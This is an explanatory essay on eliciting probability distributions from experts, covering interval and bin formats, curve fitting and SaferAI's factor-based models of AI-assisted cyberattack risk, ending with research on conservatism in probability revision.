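In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the format on epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists. Across three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a good deal better than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the formats, asking four questions instead of three reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be large or almost nothing.

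Asking for a moderate confidence level may also help. Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. If Carla says she is 99% confident in her limits, the facilitator could ask for a narrower range that she is 80% confident in.

The facilitator should also ask for reasons while Carla considers the extremes. "Suppose the rate turned out to be 20. What happened?" is a better prompt than "Are you sure?" Carla might answer that a faulty update to a popular agent reached hundreds of companies overnight, and then decide that 15 was too low. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people became less confident in an answer after looking for evidence against it.

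### Quantiles

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, includes a method based on quartiles, the values that divide a distribution into four equally likely parts. European food safety experts used it in *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, an assessment of a bacterium that kills olive trees and other plants. Each expert first gave the 1% and 99% quantiles, then the median, and then the lower and upper quartiles.

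Most of these questions avoid small probabilities. To find Carla's median, the facilitator looks for a rate at which she would be equally willing to bet on "higher" or "lower". For the lower quartile, he asks her to suppose that the true rate is below her median and to pick the point that divides this lower half into two equally likely parts, so she doesn't have to imagine a 25% probability. She does have to judge small probabilities directly for the two outer quantiles, which matter most for rare disasters.

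Asking for the two ends separately is no guarantee against overprecision. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that it helped modestly, but it made no difference to the hit rate in an experiment by Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. They had 103 residents of Pittsburgh forecast the highest temperature on a day one month ahead in three formats:

| Format | 90% intervals containing the truth | Average width |
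|---|---|---|
| Two limits of a 90% interval | 74% | 23.6°F |
| 5% and 95% quantiles | 74% | 33.2°F |
| Probabilities for preset bins | 88% | 31.8°F |

The quantile answers were on average as wide as those from the bins, but a few enormous ranges had pulled the average up.

### Bins and drawn histograms

In the third format, participants saw every possible temperature, mostly in steps of 10°F. They gave each step a probability, and the total had to be 100%. Haran and colleagues then calculated a 90% interval from these answers. These intervals covered more of the possible temperatures than those from the other formats, but their midpoints were no closer to the truth, so people hadn't become better at guessing the temperature.

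In a second experiment, with 116 online participants, bins raised the hit rate from 29% to 74%, which is still well short of 90%. The hit rates from these experiments are also less reliable than you would expect from the number of participants. Everyone in the first experiment was forecasting a day with a high between 67°F and 73°F, so one unusually cold week could have made most of the intervals miss at once.

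A histogram is a bar chart of such probabilities, and many online tools let people draw one. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) showed people a series of numbers and asked about the distribution behind them. Quantiles and averages calculated from the histograms people drew were more accurate than those they stated directly. But those participants had just seen the data, while Carla has to assemble her distribution from scattered experience.

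Rothschild (2012), in *Expectations*, tried a version closer to her situation. Participants gave a best guess about a quantity such as petrol prices or cinema receipts, then distributed 100 chances over nine bins around that guess. If they put more than half into one bin, the program divided that bin further. Their distributions were slightly too narrow, by about as much as the ranges other participants stated directly. But people with narrower distributions were more accurate, a link that was weak or absent when people stated a range or said how confident they were. This suggests that the width of the distributions gave some information about who knew more.

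### Does giving a distribution make people less confident?

Haran and colleagues thought that bins work because they force people to consider outcomes they would otherwise overlook. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suggested that someone who sees eight empty boxes may instead feel obliged to put a little probability in each, even in those they consider impossible. This would widen the interval without making the person any less confident.

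To separate the two explanations, they measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants in ten studies predicted sports results or other people's preferences, and some also gave a full distribution. All then rated their confidence in their best guess, said how likely it was to be about right and, in one study, decided whether to bet on it.

Participants were overconfident from the start. In one study of American football scores, they gave their guesses an average 60.5% chance of being within five points of the result, but only 37.7% were. Giving a distribution usually made them more overconfident. In four of the studies, people who gave a distribution put their chance of being right about 4 to 5.5 percentage points higher than people who gave only a best guess. In some others, giving a distribution made no clear difference. In the study that varied the order, distributions had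 much the same effect whether people gave them before or after their best guess.

Two further studies support the suspicion about empty boxes. Some participants first ticked the ranges they considered possible, then assigned probabilities across all the ranges, ticked or not. More than 60% of them gave some probability to a range they had just left unticked. Assigning probabilities raised confidence, but ticking ranges alone did not. Hu and Simmons think people put most of the probability near their own guess, then look at the result and feel that it confirms the guess.

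The two sets of results are compatible, since Hu and Simmons also found that bins gave wider intervals than direct questions in most of their comparisons. A risk model uses Carla's distribution, not her feeling of confidence, so extra width is useful if it makes her intervals contain the truth as often as they should. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the width comes from reflection or from a reluctance to leave boxes empty. But width that comes from reluctance depends on how many boxes the form has, and the facilitator can't assume that Carla now appreciates how uncertain she is. He should use the same kind of form for the practice questions and check her hit rate on them. Hu and Simmons recruited members of the public online, so experts may react differently.

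### How the bins change the answer

People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are shown, so their answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. This effect is known as partition dependence. O'Hagan describes an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) on reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw seven categories of reasons. The other saw three of these plus "all other problems", and gave the three a higher probability than the first group did.

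Splitting a numerical range can also raise the total probability people give it. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. When the lowest bin was "less than 60", participants gave it an average probability of 7.7%. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", they gave the two parts a combined 10.4%. He warns that the sample was too small to prove the effect.

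For incident rates, the effect could decide the result. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 40% chance that the rate is above 5 a year, but her answers move a quarter of the way towards an even spread:

| Bins on the form | Even spread gives "above 5" | Carla reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–50, over 50 | 80% | 50% |
| 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–5, over 5 | 20% | 35% |

A company that wanted a reassuring number could get one by choosing the second form, without asking anybody to lie.

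Bins also affect the spread. In Haran and colleagues' second temperature experiment, changing either the range on the form or the number of bins changed the width of people's 90% intervals. The effect may come from the size of each bin, since doubling the total range left the average interval width at about 33.5°F when every bin covered 10°F. Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, found that the position and length of bins heavily influenced both the mean and the standard deviation of the answers.

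A second habit pulls people's answers the other way, towards the middle of the form. In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues told 379 people that a computer would pick its bid in an auction at random, with every bid in the range equally likely. After passing a test on this, the participants distributed 100% over five equal bins and earned more for accurate answers. The correct answer was 20% in each bin, but 72.6% of participants answered something else. On average they put 27.7% in the middle bin and about 14% in each of the outer ones, which makes the standard deviation about 12% too small.

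A person who knows the true distribution may still report one that is too concentrated, so a drawn distribution may not directly show what someone believes. Some participants may nevertheless have believed what they drew, because Crosetto and colleagues found that mistakes in the test didn't explain the pattern and that people who expected higher bids from the computer tended to bid more themselves.

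Centring the bins on the expert's best guess, as Rothschild's program does, keeps the form from pulling her towards somebody else's number, but may strengthen the pull towards her own. A sensible check is to ask Carla about the same belief in a second format. If her bins imply a 25% chance of a rate above 15, but she gave 15 as her 90% quantile, which implies a 10% chance, the facilitator should point out the conflict and let her resolve it.

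### Several point predictions

Some experts dislike stating probabilities at all. Eyting and Schmidt avoid the problem by asking for several estimates of the same quantity, each under a different penalty for error. If someone asks how long a project will take, you might say 10 days. You might say 12 if finishing late would be much worse than finishing early, and 8 if finishing early would be much worse.

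The penalties determine which quantile a person should report. Suppose that each incident above Carla's prediction costs her €9 and each incident below it costs her €1. Raising the prediction slightly costs €1 per unit if the truth is lower and saves €9 if it is higher. She should keep raising it until

1 × P(truth is lower) = 9 × P(truth is higher)

which is where the truth has a 90% chance of being lower. This is her 90% quantile, and reversing the penalties gives her 10% quantile.

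In Eyting and Schmidt's laboratory experiment, this format was faster than bins, and participants found it easier. Their answers also agreed better with a decision they made afterwards. The format gave more accurate distributions when participants had received different information, but neither format was better on every measure. If a rate can't be observed, the facilitator can't base a payment on it and would have to describe an imaginary one. He could ask Carla how many incidents she would budget for if each incident missing from the budget cost nine times as much as each extra one included.

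### Very small probabilities

All these formats work poorly for events that almost never happen. A form that accepts only whole percentages offers nothing between 0% and 1%. An expert who thinks an event has a 1 in 50,000 chance must either call it impossible or overstate its probability by a factor of 500. If one in ten such experts enters 1% and the rest enter 0%, their average is 0.1%, which is still 50 times too high.

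Asking for "1 in X" removes this floor and makes it natural to think in factors of ten. But a larger X means a smaller probability, which tired respondents can get backwards, and averages of X are misleading. If one expert says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 10,000, the mean probability is 0.505%, or about 1 in 198. The mean of the two X values is 5,050, which would make the event look about 25 times rarer.

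Experts often find it easier to judge a count in a large group, as in "Among 100,000 companies that use such an agent for a year, how many would suffer this?" The facilitator can add familiar risks for comparison, but these should span several factors of ten, because the expert would anchor on a single one. Rewording the question can't replace experience that the expert lacks. If Carla can't say why her answer is 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 100,000, the distribution should cover both, or the facilitator should split the event into more frequent steps.

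### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Questions about when something will happen have a similar problem, including in the best-known surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, the research group that runs these surveys, asks some respondents how many years it will be until an AI milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. It asks others how likely the milestone is within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. Both versions elicit points on the same curve, but answers to the fixed-years version tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages across the two versions.

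The average is a reasonable compromise, although the truth may not lie between the two. With a single expert, the facilitator can do better by asking both ways. If, in 2026, the expert gives a milestone a 50% chance of happening by 2040 and later a 30% chance of happening "within 14 years", she has contradicted herself, and her explanation may be more useful than either number.

A question about a rate can also fix either the probability or the value. "What number are you 90% sure the true rate is below?" fixes the probability, like a quantile question, while "How likely is the true rate to be below 15?" fixes the value, like a bin.

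### Fitting a curve to 1, 4 and 15

Carla is 80% confident that the rate lies between 1 and 15 incidents a year, and her best guess is 4. A risk model needs a full probability distribution, and a lognormal is a natural choice because it excludes negative rates and allows a long upper tail.

If the remaining 20% is split evenly, 1 is her 10% quantile and 15 is her 90% quantile. On a log scale the curve is normal, so its centre μ lies halfway between the logarithms of the limits. In a normal distribution, the 90% quantile is 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre, which gives the standard deviation σ:

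μ = (ln 1 + ln 15)/2 = 1.354

σ = (ln 15 − ln 1)/(2 × 1.2816) = 1.057

The median is e^μ = 3.9, the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2) = 6.8 and the mode is e^(μ − σ²) = 1.3. Carla's best guess of 4 is almost equal to the median and about three times the mode.

Analysts don't always read a best guess as a median. *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* treats it as a mode because the experts had to name the "most likely value", and Murray and colleagues also describe their three-point estimates as a mode with a confidence interval. Taken literally, that wording does ask for the mode. A lognormal can have its mode at 4 and 80% of its probability between 1 and 15, but it is a very different curve:

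| | 4 read as the median | 4 read as the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Mean | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| Chance of a rate below 1 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Chance of a rate above 15 | 10% | 19% |

The expected number of incidents rises by half only because of how the analyst interprets one word. The facilitator can avoid this by asking for a value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. He should also ask how Carla would split the remaining 20% between values above and below her range, because her confidence level doesn't determine the split.

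The type of curve matters as well, mostly in the tail. A gamma distribution with the same 10% and 90% quantiles also has a mean of 6.8, but its median is 5.1, further from Carla's best guess than the lognormal's. Its 99% quantile is 29 incidents a year, compared with 45 for the lognormal. Carla's answers don't show which curve fits her beliefs better that far into the tail. If the decision depends on the worst 1% of cases, the facilitator needs to ask her about them.

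### Rescaling to 90%

Experts in an IDEA exercise choose their own confidence levels, so analysts have to bring their intervals to a common level before comparing them. The usual method stretches each side in proportion:

new limit = best guess ± distance to the old limit × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

Converting Carla's 80% interval to a 90% one uses a factor of 90/80 = 1.125. The lower limit becomes 4 − 3 × 1.125 = 0.6 and the upper limit becomes 4 + 11 × 1.125 = 16.4. A higher target should widen the interval, which is worth checking because *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* prints the fraction the other way round, and applying that formula literally would narrow the interval.

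The method fails when the stated confidence is low. If Carla had been only 50% confident, the factor would have been 1.8 and the lower limit −1.4 incidents a year. For a probability, the upper limit can exceed 100%. Cutting such limits off at 0 or 100% removes the impossible values, but the stretched interval may still be wrong.

Even where the limits look sensible, they are usually too narrow. Proportional stretching is right for a flat distribution, in which each extra unit of width adds the same probability. Most beliefs put less probability towards the ends, so the last few percentage points require much more width. If Carla's belief were a normal curve centred on her best guess, the stretched "90%" interval would contain 85% of the probability, or only 78% if she had started from 50% confidence. The 90% interval of her lognormal runs from 0.7 to 22, whereas stretching put the upper limit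 at 16.4. An analyst who has already fitted a curve should therefore read the 90% interval from it, and use proportional stretching only for quick comparisons on a screen.

### Feedback and revision

The curve implies a 5% chance of more than 22 incidents a year, but Carla has never said this herself, so the facilitator has to ask whether she agrees. He should state the implications plainly: an even chance that the rate is between 1.9 and 7.9, a 1 in 20 chance that it is above 22, and a 1 in 100 chance that it is above 45. The experts in the plant health assessment also reviewed the fitted curve before they accepted it.

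Suppose Carla replies that 22 is too high for a 1-in-20 chance, because most of these companies keep backups that would hold the cost below €100,000. She is now 90% sure of her original limits, not 80%. Her three rates and the median of 3.9 stay the same, but σ falls to 0.82 and the mean falls from 6.8 to 5.4 expected incidents, a drop of a fifth.

She may have revised the curve because the first version misstated her belief, or because she felt more comfortable with a different number. Her reason helps to tell which, since somebody can check how many companies keep backups. The facilitator should keep both versions and the reason for the change. He shouldn't hint at the answer he expects, or the final curve will partly reflect his beliefs.

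## Breaking a misuse frequency into parts that experts can estimate

Carla could judge how often agents delete customer records because she investigates such failures for a living. Hardly anyone has such experience of the whole path from a criminal's plan to a company's loss. A police analyst may know how many ransomware gangs are active (ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays). A security consultant may know how often intruders get past a company's defences, and an insurer may know what an attack costs. A facilitator can combine their knowledge by splitting the frequency into factors, asking about each separately and multiplying the answers.

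In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first detailed attempts to break misuse frequencies into parts that experts can estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using the method from a companion paper by Murray and colleagues.

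### Four factors

Each of the nine models has the same basic form:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The first three factors give the incident rate, here successful attacks a year, and the fourth converts that rate into a monetary figure. Actors and attempts are separate factors because AI may lead more people into crime and may also let existing criminals work faster. An expert who has to judge both effects at once can easily forget one.

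The probability of success is the probability that an attacker gets into the network, gains control of more of it, and then steals or locks the data. If these stages succeed 20%, 40% and 25% of the time, the whole attack succeeds in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2% of attempts. Multiplying the probabilities works only if experts estimate each one for attackers who have already passed the earlier stages.

Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, and an attacker passes each of three stages 60% of the time. The other half have strong defences, and the attacker passes each stage 10% of the time. Averaged over all companies, every stage has a 35% success rate, and 0.35³ is 4.3%. But the true probability of a successful attack is the average of 0.6³ and 0.1³, which is 10.9%. An attacker who has passed the first stage is probably inside a weakly defended company, so the chance of passing the second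 is 53%, not 35%. If experts picture an average company at every stage, the product of their estimates will therefore be far too low.

Analysts also have to decide how finely to split an attack. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until they think an expert can estimate each part, but they stop when data exist for a whole stage but not for the different ways through it. An expert who knows how often gangs get into networks doesn't need to know how they do it. Analysts who list the methods instead will probably miss some. If they list two independent ways in, with success rates of 20% and 10%, the chance that at least one works is 28%. Including another independent way that they overlooked, also with a 10% success rate, would have raised this to 35%.

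Splitting a frequency into parts can also make the answers inconsistent with each other. One expert may picture a slow, careful intruder at the first stage, while another pictures a fast, noisy one at the second. The product of their answers may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

### The baseline without AI

The analysts first estimate every factor for criminals who get no real help from AI. SaferAI used figures from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, mostly from the years before criminals widely adopted AI. Like other records of misuse, these sources omit most failed attempts, so data on how often a single stage succeeds are rare.

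A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. Reviewers who see a finished model may just accept its numbers, so Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and three numbers, and small errors are harder to spot than large ones.

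### Benchmark tasks as levels of capability

Experts can't say how much AI will help criminals without knowing how capable the AI is. SaferAI describes the AI's capability by the hardest task it can solve on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each one indicates its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

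For each factor, the experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the factor would be if that task were the hardest one an AI model could solve and the criminals had full access to the model. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The analysts interpolate between the experts' estimates, so they can test a new model on the benchmark and estimate the factor without consulting the experts again.

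This saves a lot of work, but the link between benchmark and crime can be weak. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, although many attacks begin with a deceptive message. A model may also solve a hard task but fail an easier one. SaferAI assumed full access, meaning that the model's safeguards have failed, because determined criminals could get around most safeguards at the time. With better safeguards, the formula would need another factor for the chance of getting past them.

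### A pilot with one stage and five tasks

SaferAI had tried the idea on a single stage earlier in 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully once it had tricked its way into a large company. They told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

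Seven experts answered questions about five Cybench tasks in a two-hour online workshop. They had 15 minutes per task to read the material, make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it. The researchers later excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The remaining estimates of the probability were 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else about the attacks changed, the number of successful ones would rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 in the second.

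Much of the width of the second range comes from a disagreement between the two groups. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solved hard problems for them would help a lot. Group B thought that competition exercises are neater and more isolated than real attacks, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For the second-hardest task, Group A's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, and Group B's were both 33%. The average of the five is 48%, which falls between the two groups' estimates.

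The discussion seems to have widened this gap. The group averages for that task were 18 percentage points apart before it and 25 points apart afterwards, mostly because one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%. The groups talked separately, so neither had to answer the other's argument. Five people are too few to prove much, but a facilitator who splits a panel should at least pass each group's reasons to the other before the final estimates.

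More hacking exercises would not settle the dispute, because the groups disagreed about what such exercises show. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how people perform a realistic task with and without AI. They also found that the question had been too vague. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task once or consistently. The later method's nine-in-ten rule settles that last point. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

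### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

For the full study, Murray and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which panelists estimate separately, discuss their answers and reasons, and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company by a gang at the middle level of a five-level scale of attacker capability, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

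Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. Each estimate included the four numbers of the IDEA format and a written reason, so the first round alone required about 200 numbers per person. The experts worked alone, then met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, generalists selected for their accurate record in forecasting tournaments. Afterwards they revised their estimates. Because the process takes weeks or months, SaferAI used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios and language models in the role of experts for the other eight.

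The researchers checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their best guess was far from the group's average. An expert who knows that eight informed colleagues disagree with her has some reason to be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the interval and the distance from the group's average, where 1 means that the widest intervals always go with the largest distances and 0 means no relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were much less certain when their guess was far from the average, while others were about equally certain regardless of the distance.

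This measure doesn't assess accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong and the lone dissenter right. It may also make the experts look better than they are. Numbers of attackers are far larger than probabilities, so their intervals and distances will be larger too. If the calculation pooled the two kinds of factor without adjusting for size, some of the correlation would appear even if the experts had ignored their colleagues.

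The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The greater disagreement about quantities may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. It still suggests spending more of a study's discussion on quantities, where a tenfold disagreement changes the total tenfold.

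One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline they were given. Taken literally, this means that access to AI would make criminals much less effective. The expert may have neglected the base rate, or overlooked the baseline among so many other numbers. Another expert gave the same estimate for every task associated with one factor, as if the AI's capability made no difference. A form that compares each answer with the baseline could catch both cases while the expert is still available to explain them.

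### Turning the answers into curves

SaferAI fits a beta distribution to each expert's answers about a probability. For quantities it uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a lower limit a to an upper limit b, with its peak at m. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of active gangs is 100 and is 90% sure that the number lies between 40 and 250. If the analyst used 40 and 250 as the curve's endpoints, a and b, the mean would be 115, but the curve would assign no probability to values outside her interval, where she places 10%. SaferAI therefore adjusts a and b numerically until the curve fits the expert's interval. In this example, a curve from about 14 to 380 leaves 5% of the probability on each side of her interval and has a mean of 132.

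The curve still rules out more than 380 gangs. Such a limit may be acceptable for the number of gangs, but it is risky for estimates of damage, because a few enormous losses can make up much of the average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to judge, and suggest modelling them separately.

### Multiplying three uncertain factors

Lognormal curves make it possible to do the multiplication by hand, because the product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. Take these estimates for one kind of attack:

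| Factor | Median | 90% interval | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 40 to 250 | 0.557 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 4 to 25 | 0.557 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | 0.843 |

The formula for σ, the standard deviation on the log scale, is the same as for Carla's curve, with 1.645 in place of 1.2816 because these are 90% intervals.

The medians multiply to 100 × 10 × 0.02 = 20 successful attacks a year. If the errors in the three factors are independent, their squared standard deviations add up:

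σ² = 0.557² + 0.557² + 0.843² = 1.33, so σ = 1.154

The mean is 20 × e^(σ²/2), or about 39 attacks. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ) = 6.67 gives a 90% interval of 3 to 133 attacks.

Multiplying the three best guesses gives 20 attacks, about half the mean. Multiplying the three lower limits together and the three upper limits together gives a range from 0.8 to 500, which is too wide if the errors are independent.

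The product of Beta and PERT curves generally has no simple formula, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one random value from the curve for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The products approximate the distribution of the total.

The calculation also shows which factor deserves more research, which an expert's estimate of the total alone could not. The probability of success accounts for just over half of σ². If a study established that it was exactly 2%, the interval for successful attacks would shrink from 3–133 to about 5–73. Knowing the exact number of actors would narrow it only to about 4–105.

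### When the errors move together

Independence is often a poor assumption. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model which is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If the experts have underestimated the model at one stage, they have probably underestimated it at the next. The median stays at 20 attacks in all of the following cases, but the mean and the interval depend heavily on the correlation between the errors (measured on the log scale):

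| Correlation between each pair of factors | Mean | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 39 | 3 to 133 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 1.4 to 281 |
| 1 (perfect) | 136 | 0.8 to 500 |

If the errors are perfectly correlated, all factors reach their extremes together, and their standard deviations add up to 1.957. The range of 0.8 to 500 is then correct, and the mean is 3.5 times as high as with independent errors.

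The factors can also be negatively correlated. For example, AI may draw in many beginners, who raise the number of actors but lower the average chance of success. A correlation of −0.5 between these two factors, with the third independent, would reduce the mean to 31 attacks and the interval to 4–92.

Analysts could ask experts about the correlations between factors, but the number of pairs grows quickly. According to Jackson and colleagues, a model with five factors has ten pairs and one with ten factors has 45, and most current models assume independence. Estimating every pair would add many uncertain numbers to a model that already has too many. Analysts can more practically calculate the result twice, once with no correlation and once with a strong one. If both results lead to the same decision, they don't need the exact correlation.

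SaferAI deals with part of the problem by picking one expert at random, drawing every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplying them, and then repeating the process. Suppose Dana expects 50 actors, 5 attempts each and a 1% success rate, while Erik expects 200 actors, 20 attempts each and a 4% success rate. Dana's total is 2.5 successful attacks a year and Erik's is 160. With equal weights, the mean is 81. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine Dana's few actors with Erik's high success rate, and the mean would be 39.

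This method accounts for Erik being more pessimistic than Dana about everything. It misses any correlation among Erik's own errors, because the computer still draws his factors independently after fixing the level of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues found that the experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario gave a very lopsided distribution of total damage, with a mean above the 75th percentile. The same is true of the example with perfect correlation, where the mean is 136 attacks but three-quarters of the probability lies below 75. A report on such a distribution should give the median as well as the mean.

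### Asking about the outcome directly

Critics of this approach would rather show experts an AI model, with everything testers know about it, and ask directly how much damage it will cause in a year. The experts can then allow for effects that none of the factors cover. For example, a profitable attack may attract imitators, heavy losses may lead companies to spend more on defence, and criminals may already have robbed the easiest victims.

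The critics also doubt that agreement on narrow questions is worth much. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree with how the analysts connected the factors. The model's estimate then doesn't show this dispute, because the analysts chose the structure and the experts only filled in the numbers.

Murray and colleagues argue that a broad question forces experts to weigh many considerations at once, which makes their answers less accurate. SaferAI's researchers add that experts answering it may have different attacks in mind, so the facilitator can't tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. The total also doesn't show which factor AI changes most, which a company needs to know to choose its safeguards. They cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better judgements when they estimated a quantity in parts, but accept that these may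 not apply to AI risk and that multiplying the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain.

The dispute is about whether experts make larger errors when they weigh everything in their heads or when they use a model that omits something important. The pilot offers some support for both sides. Its experts interpreted even a narrow question in different ways, and their interpretations of a broad one would probably have varied more. But their main disagreement was about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks, which would have affected an estimate of the total just as much.

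Neither side has evidence from a direct comparison of the two methods on AI risks, but a facilitator can ask both kinds of question. Suppose an expert accepts the figures of 100 actors and 10 attempts each, but expects only 5 successful attacks a year when asked directly. Her answer implies that 0.5% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, which is at the very bottom of the interval in the example. She may explain that companies will strengthen their defences after the first few attacks, which she hadn't considered when she judged the stages one by one. In that case, she needs to lower her estimate of the success rate. Or she may realise that she forgot how many attempts there would be, and raise her direct estimate.

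### Opponents who react and attacks nobody modelled

Jackson and colleagues report that the critics' point about changing defences also came up at a workshop of 22 experts. Several of the paper's authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so some of the criticism comes from people who built these models. Most current risk models represent one likely attack against a fixed defence. In reality, attackers and defenders both adjust during an attack that lasts for days, and their methods change from month to month.

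Analysts could include these reactions, for example by letting the success rate fall as the number of attacks rises. But this requires estimates of how quickly companies respond, and there is little data on that. The alternative is to keep the model simple and revise it often. Participants mostly agreed that a fixed timetable alone isn't enough, and that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision. SaferAI uses "state of the art" to mean AI models tested by October 2025, so its results for them are not estimates for the models of a year later.

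The models also leave out most possible attacks. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker type, target and method, of which SaferAI modelled nine. It chose those nine partly because they were common or because AI seemed likely to make a difference, so they probably cover much more of the damage than nine out of 560 suggests. But the method can't include an attack that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many such models in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is large enough to act on, but not that an AI model is safe to release. And if the experts overestimated the risk from the attacks that the analysts included, the result may not even be a lower bound.

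Modeling each attack in more detail wouldn't solve this. Participants worried that, with such sparse data, detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy and their results would depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. They preferred to use several models with different structures. Two models' estimates of annual damage may differ by a factor of ten even though both show the same safeguard preventing more damage than another. If all the models rank the safeguards in the same order, a company can choose a safeguard without first determining the total damage.

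Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. Comparisons are safer because some errors cancel out. If the baseline has three times too many gangs, the totals with and without AI are both three times too high, but their ratio is still right. Errors in the experts' estimates of how much AI helps do not cancel out, and the two groups in the pilot disagreed on those estimates.

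For some risks, even a comparison may require more knowledge than anyone has. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, but considers the error bars for certain risks unacceptably large. For those risks, it recommends that risk managers work through possible harms systematically and communicate the level of risk clearly without a number. Whether to give a numerical estimate depends on the decision it informs as well as the width of the interval. A range of 0.8 to 500 attacks a year is good enough for a company that would add the same safeguard at either end, but not for one that may release its model only if it expects fewer than 50.

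## Base-rate neglect and conservatism in point estimates

SaferAI gave the experts in its pilot a probability of 25% and asked them to revise it for five benchmark tasks. Nobody knows the correct answers, so we can't tell whether the experts revised too much or too little. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied such revisions with simpler problems, for which Bayes' theorem gives the right answer. In some experiments people gave too little weight to new evidence, and in others they gave too little to the base rate.

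### Chips from a bag

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) showed participants poker chips drawn from a bag that held either mostly red or mostly blue chips. Participants knew the proportions and stated how likely each kind of bag was. In three experiments, they usually revised their starting probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem requires, which is called conservatism.

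In *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a review of this research, Benjamin (2019) quotes an example that Edwards later used. One urn holds 70% red chips and the other 70% blue. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, eight red and four blue. When asked how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn, most people say 70% or 80%.

Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Red chips outnumber blue ones by four, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the probability is 97%. An answer of 70% would be correct after a single red chip.

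Phillips and Edwards found that the starting probabilities did not affect how conservative people were, but that people were less conservative when each chip revealed less about the bag. According to Benjamin, participants gave less extreme answers as probabilities than as odds, so some of the apparent conservatism came from the answer scale.

To explain the rest, psychologists have suggested that people may underestimate how much a sample reveals, find it hard to combine many pieces of information, or dislike coming close to certainty. Benjamin finds some evidence for each, but dislike of near-certainty can't be the full explanation, because people's answers also differ between problems that have the same correct answer.

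### Engineers and lawyers

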